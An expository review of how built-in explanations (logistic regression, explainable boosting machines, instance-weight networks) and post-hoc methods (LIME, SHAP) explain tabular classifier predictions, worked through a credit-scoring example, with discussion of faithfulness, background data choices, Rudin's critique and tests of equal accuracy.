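# Built-in and post-hoc explanations of tabular classifiers: how faithfulness and usefulness are measured

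## What built-in explanations, LIME and SHAP say about one prediction

A tabular classifier is a program that assigns a row of a table, such as the record of a loan applicant or a patient, to a class. The table's columns are called features. Lenders use these classifiers to identify borrowers who may default, and payment companies use them to detect fraud. Most classifiers first compute a probability, and the people who run them choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. People who have to act on the result, or answer for it, often want to know why a particular case got its probability, and explainable machine learning is the field that tries to explain this.

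A classifier's prediction can be explained in two main ways. A glass-box model is simple enough for a person to follow its computation, and a built-in explanation is an account of one prediction taken directly from that computation. A black-box model, such as a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, is too complex for that, so researchers apply a separate method to the finished model to get a post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a broad survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), gives the usual view that built-in explanations are likely to be more faithful, that post-hoc explanations may miss what the model actually based a prediction on, and that models simple enough to read tend to lose accuracy on hard problems. These are empirical claims, but they are harder to test than they seem,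 partly because two explanations of the same prediction can contain numbers that measure different things.

Most explanations of tabular predictions are attributions, which give each feature a number for its part in the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for one output among the inputs, and argue that no method does this without assumptions. The result depends heavily on the reference point, because credit for a high risk score only makes sense relative to some other score the applicant might have had. Methods differ in which one they use.

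### One applicant and two kinds of number

Many classifiers compute in log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below, with no upper or lower limit. A model can therefore add effects on this scale without producing a probability greater than 1. Logistic regression, the simplest case, multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability.

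Take a lender whose logistic regression uses debt, late payments and income. Each feature is on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average borrower and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The features are also statistically independent, which real borrowers' features hardly ever are. The model is:

log-odds of default = −1.0 + 0.8 × debt + 0.5 × late payments − 0.6 × income

One applicant has debt of 1.5, late payments of 2 and income of −0.5. Debt adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the log-odds, late payments add 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and income adds −0.6 × −0.5 = 0.3. Adding the constant, −1.0, gives log-odds of 1.5, a probability of about 0.82. An applicant who is average on every feature has log-odds of −1.0, a probability of about 0.27.

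The numbers 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3 are contributions, the amounts by which the applicant's value for each feature moved the prediction away from the prediction for the average borrower. The coefficients 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 are slopes, the rates at which the log-odds would change if the feature changed a little. Both sets come from the same calculation and are correct, but they rank the features differently. The order is debt, late payments, income by contribution, and debt, income, late payments by size of slope. The sign for income also differs, because the applicant's below-average income pushed the risk up (+0.3), while earning more would bring it down (−0.6).

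The contributions explain why the bank put an applicant's risk at 82% instead of 27%, while the slopes show which way and how fast the score would move as a feature changes. Neither shows what would happen in the world if the applicant paid off a loan, because the model only holds associations found in past data. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that, even in a model this easy to read, a coefficient no longer fully describes its feature's contribution to the output when features are correlated.

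### Terms, paths and generated weights

An additive model relaxes the logistic regression by replacing each straight line with a curve. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is the version that turns up most often in comparisons with black-box models. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, the paper on the software package that introduced it, give its form as:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

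Here g is the link function (log-odds, for a classifier), each fⱼ is a function of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is an optional function of two features. The EBM learns these functions by boosting, a procedure that adds many small trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Each step works on only one feature, which makes the EBM readable. Training cycles through the features with a very low learning rate, so that their order does not matter and correlated features are treated evenly. After training, each function is in effect a lookup table. To score an applicant, the model finds the entry for each feature, adds the entries and converts the sum into a probability. Those entries are the explanation, so *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls an EBM's explanations of single predictions exact.

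Despite this restriction, the EBM predicted about as well as boosted trees on census income and card fraud data. Nori and colleagues compared models at default settings by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the income data, the EBM scored 0.928, level with the boosted-tree package LightGBM and ahead of logistic regression at 0.907. On the fraud data, it scored 0.975, slightly behind logistic regression (0.979) and the boosted-tree package XGBoost (0.981).

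A single decision tree gives a different kind of explanation. It sends each case through a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the prediction. For the loan applicant, the path might be "late payments above 1, debt above 1, therefore high risk". This rule gives no number for any feature and may not mention income at all. A reader can check it in seconds. But Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that reporting the path doesn't help when the model consists of many trees, because there are hundreds of paths.

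The Saabas method is a heuristic that turns a decision path into an attribution by crediting each split with the change it makes in the expected output. Lundberg and colleagues show that it favours splits far from the root. Suppose a tree predicts default only when debt and late payments are both high, and each condition holds for half of all borrowers, independently. For a borrower who meets both conditions, the expected output is 0.25 at the root, 0.5 after the first split and 1 after the second. The feature tested first gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5, although both play the same role in the function. An explanation based only on the model's own structure can therefore depend on the order in which the tree happens to test the features.

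The instance-weight network is a more recent attempt to have a neural network explain itself. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network whose output is a set of linear weights. For each case x the network produces fresh weights w(x), and the prediction in log-odds form is:

z = w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) × xⱼ

The last step is thus a logistic regression whose coefficients hold for this one applicant. Training fits all the weights together, with a penalty on their absolute size that favours using few features. Kadra and colleagues take wⱼ(x) × xⱼ as the attribution for feature j. They tested whether the weights generated for one case also work for nearby cases by applying each case's linear rule to its neighbours on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons. The rule correctly classified 84% of the 10 nearest neighbours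 and 77% of the nearest 200. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, explain that the weight can be read as a feature's local effect and the product as its contribution, but they also show that training alone does not ensure that either reading is correct.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to submit cases and get predictions back. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear close to one case. Their method generates a large number of artificial cases by perturbing the one in question, runs the classifier on all of them, gives each a weight according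 to how near it is to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The classifier is f, the candidate explanations g come from a family G of simple models, πₓ holds the proximity weights, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations the loss is a weighted squared error:

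L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an artificial case, z′ is its simplified description, D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a case's influence falls with distance. The penalty in the original paper limits the explanation to at most K features. The method first selects K features with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 artificial cases, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

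An ideal version of LIME for the credit model would work on the log-odds and perturb the raw feature values by small continuous amounts. The log-odds of this model lie on a plane, so the linear fit recovers that plane and the explanation is its slopes, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. The same holds approximately for curved models. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, prove that if the artificial cases come from a continuous distribution that narrows around the case, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the list of slopes at that point. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) also analyses a continuous form of LIME, alongside SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random nearby points.

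For a tree ensemble trained on tabular data, the output is a step function of the inputs, so its slope is zero at nearly every point. Gaudel and colleagues note that a sufficiently local fit to such a model returns only zero coefficients. To get nonzero coefficients, one has to widen the neighbourhood until it includes some steps. LIME's coefficients then give an average slope over a region whose size someone chose.

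### How SHAP builds an explanation

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The rule needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, namely the model's expected output when only the features in S have their actual values. Background data, the values put in place of a feature when it counts as absent, fill in the rest. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is:

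φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when feature i is added to S. The sum is therefore the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every order in which the applicant's features could be revealed one at a time.

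With the average borrower as background, the credit model gives v = −1.0 before any feature is revealed. Revealing debt raises the log-odds by 1.2 whether it comes first, second or last, because the model simply adds its terms. Order doesn't matter for the other two features either, so the SHAP values are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the same as the built-in contributions. Lundberg and Lee give the general formula for linear models with independent features, where a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, i.e. coefficient × (value − mean).

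Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that SHAP recovers the individual terms of any additive model without interactions, however curved its functions. This holds even when the features are correlated, if the background values are drawn without regard to the known features. When they trained such a model and ran standard SHAP software on it, the SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. Built-in terms and SHAP should therefore give the same values on a plain additive model, apart from where each term's zero point lies. Different choices of background data produce variants of SHAP that can disagree when features are correlated, so the credit example assumes independent features.

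Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP mainly by proving that, among attributions that sum one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent feature must get zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every context (consistency). They correctly conclude that LIME, whose weights are heuristic, must break local accuracy or consistency. This counts against LIME only if the goal is to divide the prediction among the features. Gaudel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that where there is no natural reference case, slopes are desirable because their meaning is well defined.

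Computing the formula directly means evaluating every set of features. Three features make 8 sets, and thirty make over a billion. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression much like LIME's. It switches features on and off, records the expected output each time, and fits a linear model to the on-off pattern. The difference lies in the weights. A set with |z′| of the M features present gets the weight:

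π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. The weights are largest for sets with almost no features or almost all features present. With ten features, a set containing one feature gets 70 times the weight of a set containing five. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets, so its estimates have some random error.

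TreeSHAP avoids the sampling when the model consists of trees. Lundberg and colleagues use the tree structure to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. They estimate that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get comparably precise values for one kidney-disease dataset. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the exact computation to linear time. The values are exact in that they have no sampling error, but they still depend on what the method puts in place of an absent feature.

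### When features act together

SHAP values and the built-in terms no longer match once the model contains an interaction. Suppose the lender adds the term 0.4 × debt × late payments because late payments are more alarming in someone who owes a lot. For the applicant, this adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.2, which raises the log-odds to 2.7 and the probability to about 0.94.

An EBM with this pair term would display 1.2 for debt, 1.0 for late payments, 0.3 for income and 1.2 for the pair. SHAP gives only three numbers, one per feature. If debt is revealed before late payments, it adds 1.2, because late payments are still at their average of 0 and the product is 0. If debt is revealed after late payments, it adds 2.4. Each happens in half of the orderings, so debt gets the average, 1.8. Late payments likewise get the average of 1.0 and 2.2, which is 1.6, and income keeps its 0.3. SHAP has therefore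 split the interaction equally between debt and late payments. Bordt and von Luxburg show that it always divides an effect of k features into k equal parts.

The total is right, but a reader can't tell from the 1.8 whether debt is dangerous by itself or only in combination with other features. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can even receive a value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if their effects have opposite signs and cancel out.

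The built-in explanation has a weakness too. An EBM's terms add up exactly to the prediction, but once there are pair terms, the amount credited to a pair depends partly on how the terms are written. The lender could rewrite the pair term as 0.4 × debt × (late payments − 1) and add 0.4 × debt to the debt term. Every borrower would get the same prediction, but the explanation would now credit debt alone with 1.8 and the pair with 0.6. Bordt and von Luxburg describe this as an identification problem, which statisticians settle by convention.

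The slopes also change. At the applicant's position they are 0.8 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 for debt, 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1 for late payments and −0.6 for income. In the original model, multiplying the slopes by the feature values gave the contributions. Here it gives 2.4, 2.2 and 0.3. Their total of 4.9 exceeds the 3.7 to be explained because the interaction is counted twice. An instance-weight network could still use these slopes as its weights and get the prediction right, but only by shifting its constant for this applicant to −2.2, which is not the score of the average borrower or of any particular borrower. Bordt and von Luxburg make the more general point that SHAP values are unrelated to the gradient. These values depend on the case's coordinates and on the background, not on the model's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of the case.

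### What LIME does by default

Few people run the ideal LIME described above. By default, the software explains the predicted probability and, on tabular data, sorts every continuous feature into bins.

Switching from log-odds to probabilities matters less for very small perturbations. The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-odds times p × (1 − p), which is about 0.15 for this applicant, so 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 become 0.12, 0.07 and −0.09. The ranking stays the same, but every coefficient shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Over larger changes in a feature, the probability also stops following a straight line. The applicant's debt raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.55 when the other features are average, but from 0.57 to 0.82 when they have the applicant's values, so even a plain logistic regression has interactions on the probability scale.

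Binning changes what LIME's coefficients mean. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed the default code, which cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles. To make an artificial borrower, the code picks a random bin for each feature and then a value within that bin, treating the features as unrelated. It then records a 1 for each feature where the artificial borrower shares the applicant's bin and a 0 otherwise. It weights each artificial borrower by how many bins match and fits a linear model to 5,000 of them, using only the ones and zeros as inputs. The coefficient for debt therefore measures the effect of being in the top quarter for debt compared with being anywhere else. The same two researchers had already remarked in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that LIME loses its obvious link with the gradient when features are binned.

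For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the LIME coefficient in closed form. Given enough samples, it equals the model's coefficient times the average gap between the mean of the applicant's bin and the means of the other bins. If the credit features are normally distributed, the formula gives log-odds coefficients of about 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Ideal LIME (slope) | Built-in term and SHAP (contribution) | LIME with quartile bins |
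|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Late payments | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Income | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The values in the last column have the same signs and order as the contributions, so default LIME is closer to SHAP than to the slopes people often take it to estimate. But LIME's values are coarser, because every borrower in the same set of bins gets the same explanation, up to sampling noise. For example, debts of 0.7 and 3 both fall in the top quarter and both get about 1.5, though their true contributions are 0.56 and 2.4.

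Garreau and von Luxburg also found that going from four bins to five could reduce a LIME coefficient to zero for a case in the middle of the range, whatever the model's own coefficient. They regard this as a fault, and it is one if the LIME coefficient is meant to estimate slope. But if it is meant to measure the feature's contribution to the prediction, a value near zero is about right for a feature with an average value, and the four-bin result is the odd one.

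LIME's explanations can also depend heavily on the kernel width. For a linear model with binned features, the width drops out of the formula for the coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign with the width on a nonlinear model. Gaudel and colleagues, who used LIME without bins on a random forest, found that every coefficient was zero when the width was very small and that increasing the width changed the ranking of the features.

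### Faithfulness, stability and usefulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation agrees with the model's behaviour near the case being explained. A faithfulness test has to specify which quantity the explanation is meant to describe. In the credit example, the list 0.8, 0.5, −0.6 gives the slopes exactly but describes the contributions poorly, so it will score badly on a test that checks for contributions.

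Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, alters the input slightly or retrains the model. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what people do with the model, rather than how highly they rate the explanation. For example, an explanation might help a lender's staff approve better loans or notice more of the model's mistakes.

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. One that gave every applicant the numbers 1, 1 and 1 would be completely stable but would describe nothing. Default LIME has a milder version of this problem, because its explanation stays the same within each bin while the prediction changes. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a tree splits at a debt of 1, it may treat applicants at 0.99 and 1.01 quite differently, and a faithful explanation must then change abruptly too. Whether that abrupt change is a defect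 of the model is a separate question.

A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful either. The terms of an additive model with several hundred features are exact, but as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, no reader could be expected to take them in. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports field evidence from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with different versions of SHAP or with no explanation. Across 3,735 reviews, faithfulness scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. The explanations made the reviewers more confident, but no version made them more accurate.

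An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. If a lender attached the remark "income looks low, check the payslips" to every file, staff might well catch more mistakes, even when the model had not used income.

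## Setting up a fair comparison

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and that a glass-box model would have been just as accurate on most tabular problems. If both claims hold, a lender or a court has little reason to use a black box. Testing them takes some care, because it is easy to compare a well-tuned version of one approach with a poor version of the other.

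### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin reasons that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Even close agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that the score depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation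 with age and criminal history.

Rudin reports that simple and complex classifiers are often about equally accurate on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading the results and repairing the data. In one Florida county, three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box plus an explanation, but an additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

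Rudin generally expects such results because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. With finite data, this set is often large and varied, so it probably contains at least one model that people can read. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, states more bluntly that black boxes are generally unnecessary, given a well-designed interpretable alternative.

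The argument that explanations must be wrong works well against an explanation meant to replace the model, but less well against an attribution. In the interaction example, SHAP gave debt a value of 1.8. Nobody could score a new applicant with that number, but it is a correct average of what debt adds, so it is incomplete rather than false. Rudin partly concedes this by proposing to call such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The remaining dispute is whether the summary leaves out something its reader needs.

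Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that approximations can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite one study in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with heat maps over the images. The second result is about images, so it is weak evidence for tables. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues more narrowly that in science, an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means. Neither reply addresses the claim about accuracy, so a black box that is no more accurate than a readable model still needs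 some other justification.

### Three designs

A researcher can run post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME on a glass-box model such as an EBM. All the explanations then describe the same function, and the EBM's own terms show what that function computes. Any disagreement comes from the post-hoc method or from a difference in what the numbers measure. This design can't show whether the glass-box model is accurate enough to use. It also favors SHAP, which recovers the terms of an additive model without interactions almost by construction, so a good score may not carry over to a black box with many interactions.

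The direct way to test Rudin's advice is to compare a glass-box model with a separate black box of matched accuracy, such as an EBM that displays its terms and a boosted ensemble that comes with SHAP values. This is the choice a lender faces. However, the models differ as well as the explanations. Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a disagreement between their explanations doesn't show that either is wrong. In a user study, people may also decide differently simply because they saw different predictions. Restricting the study to cases where both models give nearly the same probability reduces that problem, but leaves out the cases where the choice of model matters most.

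Neural networks allow a closer match. A researcher can train the same backbone (all the layers before the output) once with an output layer that generates weights for each case and once with an ordinary output layer, then explain the ordinary network with SHAP or LIME. This shows whether the built-in weights reduce accuracy and whether they do better than explanations added afterwards. The two training runs still produce somewhat different functions, so it helps to run SHAP on the instance-weight network too. But the generated weights can't serve as ground truth the way an EBM's terms can. For an applicant with two late payments, the network could raise that feature's weight by 0.5 and lower its constant by 1 without changing the prediction.

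| What to hold constant | Post-hoc methods on a glass-box model | Glass-box model against a black box | Built-in weights against the same backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scale | Log-odds throughout | Log-odds throughout, with both models' probabilities checked against outcomes | Log-odds throughout |
| Quantity | Contributions from the same reference point | Contributions from the same reference point | Weight × value with SHAP, or weight with slope |
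| Features shown | Same number, with a fixed rule for pair terms | Same number, with a fixed rule for pair terms | Same number |
| Display | Same chart, order and wording | Same chart, order and wording | Same chart, order and wording |
| Tuning effort | One trained model; tune only the explainers | Same data splits and search budget for both models | Same layers, data splits and search budget |

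An EBM adds its terms in log-odds, while LIME explains the probability by default, so comparing their raw numbers means little. An EBM can also have terms for pairs of features, so it might need four bars for an applicant where SHAP needs three. Splitting the pair's bar between its two features makes the displays match but discards information that only the built-in explanation had. A study of the explanations as people would use them in practice should keep the pair's bar and limit both displays to the same number of bars.

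The fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is a good model for keeping the display constant. They computed eight versions of SHAP with the same approximation method and presented each with the same model score, bar chart and style of written reasons, so only the definition of an absent feature varied. On tuning, Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Comparing a carefully built additive model with a boosted ensemble at default settings is unfair in the opposite direction.

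### What SHAP puts in place of an absent feature

SHAP also needs one more setting, the background data. For a set S of known features with values x_S, the three common choices define the value v(S) as follows:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b), where b holds one chosen reference value for each absent feature.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the absent values X_rest come from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are.
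- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S], where the absent values come only from cases that share the known values.

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for conditional SHAP with two correlated features. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model is linear with coefficients β₁ and β₂, and the correlation is ρ, then:

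φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The value for the other feature has the same form with the subscripts swapped. The next example uses the lender's original model, without the interaction. Debt and late payments now follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, and income is still independent of both. For an applicant with debt of 1.5 and late payments of 2, marginal SHAP gives 1.2 for debt and 1.0 for late payments, as before.

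Under conditional SHAP, revealing the debt also raises the expected value of late payments from 0 to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the log-odds. Debt therefore gets 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 if it is revealed first. If late payments are revealed first, they get 1.0 for themselves and 0.64 for the debt they imply, which leaves 0.56 for debt. Averaging the two orders gives 1.03 for debt and 1.17 for late payments. The total is still 2.2, but late payments now rank above debt.

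| Background data | Debt | Late payments | Late payments, if the model ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (a borrower at −0.5 on both) | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.32 |

The last column gives the value for late payments in a model that uses only debt and income. Conditional SHAP still assigns late payments a value of 0.32, because they carry information about debt. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index as an input, and conditional SHAP still attributed part of the prediction to it.

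"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that marginal and conditional SHAP have different purposes. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it gives credit only to features the model uses. Conditional SHAP is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. In one experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from a lending platform, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

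Their other experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, and fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did. A biologist looking for genes to test would want conditional SHAP here, even though it describes the fitted model less closely.

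Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations that don't occur, such as, in Rozenfeld's example, a child under 16 with a driving licence. The model's output for these cases affects the explanation, even though it never learned what to predict for them. Conditional SHAP requires estimates of how every set of features predicts the others, and its explanations depend on which features are included. If the lender's table contained a duplicate of the late-payments column, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicates shows that the attribution to debt would fall from 1.03 to about 0.87, although no prediction would change. Rozenfeld favours the marginal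 version, arguing that the conditional one treats every correlation as causal in both directions.

Marginal SHAP is usually the right choice for a comparison with built-in explanations because, like an additive model's terms, it gives nothing to a feature the model ignores. The software's name isn't enough to tell which version of SHAP was used. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's definition is conditional but its calculation is marginal. TreeSHAP has a marginal version and a version that approximates the conditional one from the training cases in each leaf. Someone who used KernelSHAP on an EBM and the approximately conditional version of TreeSHAP on a boosted ensemble would be comparing two different quantities. The choice of background cases matters even within one version. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background distribution changes the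 correct answer itself, not just how noisy the estimate is.

### Effects in the model and effects in the data

Many people use SHAP and LIME to learn about the world rather than about a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business-research papers that used either method and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. It then tested whether such conclusions would be right.

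One study simulated loan approvals with a linear rule, so the true effect of each of the ten features was known, and trained a neural network that reached an AUROC of 0.93. It tested whether each explanation gave the right sign for each effect, the right ranking of the features, and the right top few features. SHAP did no better than random numbers on sign and ranking, and LIME did better than SHAP on all three tests. In another 100 simulated datasets with linear rules and independent features, SHAP got fewer than half the signs right on average when there were more than about 20 features, and LIME got only about half.

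Much of SHAP's poor showing in these results comes from the choice of target. Ragodos and colleagues scored the explanations against slopes, but SHAP values are contributions. For a linear rule, the two have opposite signs whenever a value is below average, as with the applicant's income, so a correct SHAP value would be marked as having the wrong sign about half the time. An EBM's built-in terms would fail this test in the same way. For a linear model, dividing a SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its mean turns the contribution into a slope. When Ragodos and colleagues did this, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6.

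The remaining error is a better reason for caution. Both methods recovered the true effects less well when the network predicted poorly or the features were correlated, and neither was perfect even for a network with an AUROC of 0.99. A network can predict accurately while using the features differently from the rule that produced the data, and a faithful explanation will then match the network rather than the rule. A test against true effects in the data therefore mixes errors in the explanation with errors in the model. It is useful to someone who wants to learn about loans, but it can't by itself show whether SHAP is faithful.

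### Testing for equal accuracy

Comparing a glass-box model with a black box requires a definition of "equally accurate". With a small test set, almost any difference between two AUROCs can be non-significant, so a non-significant result does not show that the models are tied, though many studies treat it that way. A better method is to decide beforehand how large a loss in AUROC would be acceptable, and then test whether the loss is smaller than that. If the lender sets this margin at 0.005, it accepts up to about five more wrongly ordered pairs in every thousand random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not.

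Let D be the black box's AUROC minus the glass-box model's, measured on the same test cases, and let SE be its standard error. The 90% confidence interval is:

D ± 1.645 × SE

The glass-box model is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval lies below the margin of 0.005, and the two models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.005 and 0.005. If the black box scores 0.845 and the glass-box model 0.842, D is 0.003. With a standard error of 0.001, the interval runs from about 0.0014 to 0.0046, so the black box is significantly better but the loss is within the margin. With a standard error of 0.004, the interval runs from about −0.0036 to 0.0096. The difference is then not significant, but the lender can't rule out a loss nearly twice as large as it was willing to accept.

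Both models score the same cases, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the standard error has to account for that. The DeLong test does so for AUROC. A study with several black boxes also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) took these precautions in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Using a margin of 0.005, they found an EBM (0.843) non-inferior to all nine alternatives, the best of which scored 0.844.

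Boosted trees were long the standard black box for comparisons on tabular data, but tabular foundation models now often beat them. These models are neural networks pre-trained on many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than the boosted-tree package CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets. An additive model that ties with XGBoost may therefore trail the best available black box, and a 2026 comparison without foundation models doesn't fully test Rudin's claim.

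The choice of glass-box model matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best, in a pattern predictable from the dataset's properties. They found no such predictable order for classification, so a researcher who wants the strongest glass-box classifier may have to try several.

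Additive models most clearly lose accuracy when features interact. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives two examples. In predicting hourly demand for shared bicycles, a model with only one-feature terms had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, against 6.6% for a neural network. The hour of the day has a different effect on workdays than at weekends, which a sum of separate curves can't represent. In predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, the one-feature model was right 72.4% of the time and the network 80.4%. Adding terms for small groups of features closed both gaps, cutting the error on the bicycle data to 6.2% and raising accuracy on the tree data to 82.2%. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models still lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, and adding more terms is less useful there, because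 people struggle to read a term that involves four or five features.

### Using an additive model to check SHAP

Enouen and Liu use this weakness of additive models to test SHAP. They advise training an additive model on the same data as the black box. If it easily matches the black box's accuracy, or can learn to reproduce its predictions, SHAP values on that dataset can generally be trusted. If it does neither, the SHAP values probably don't show interactions that the black box relies on.

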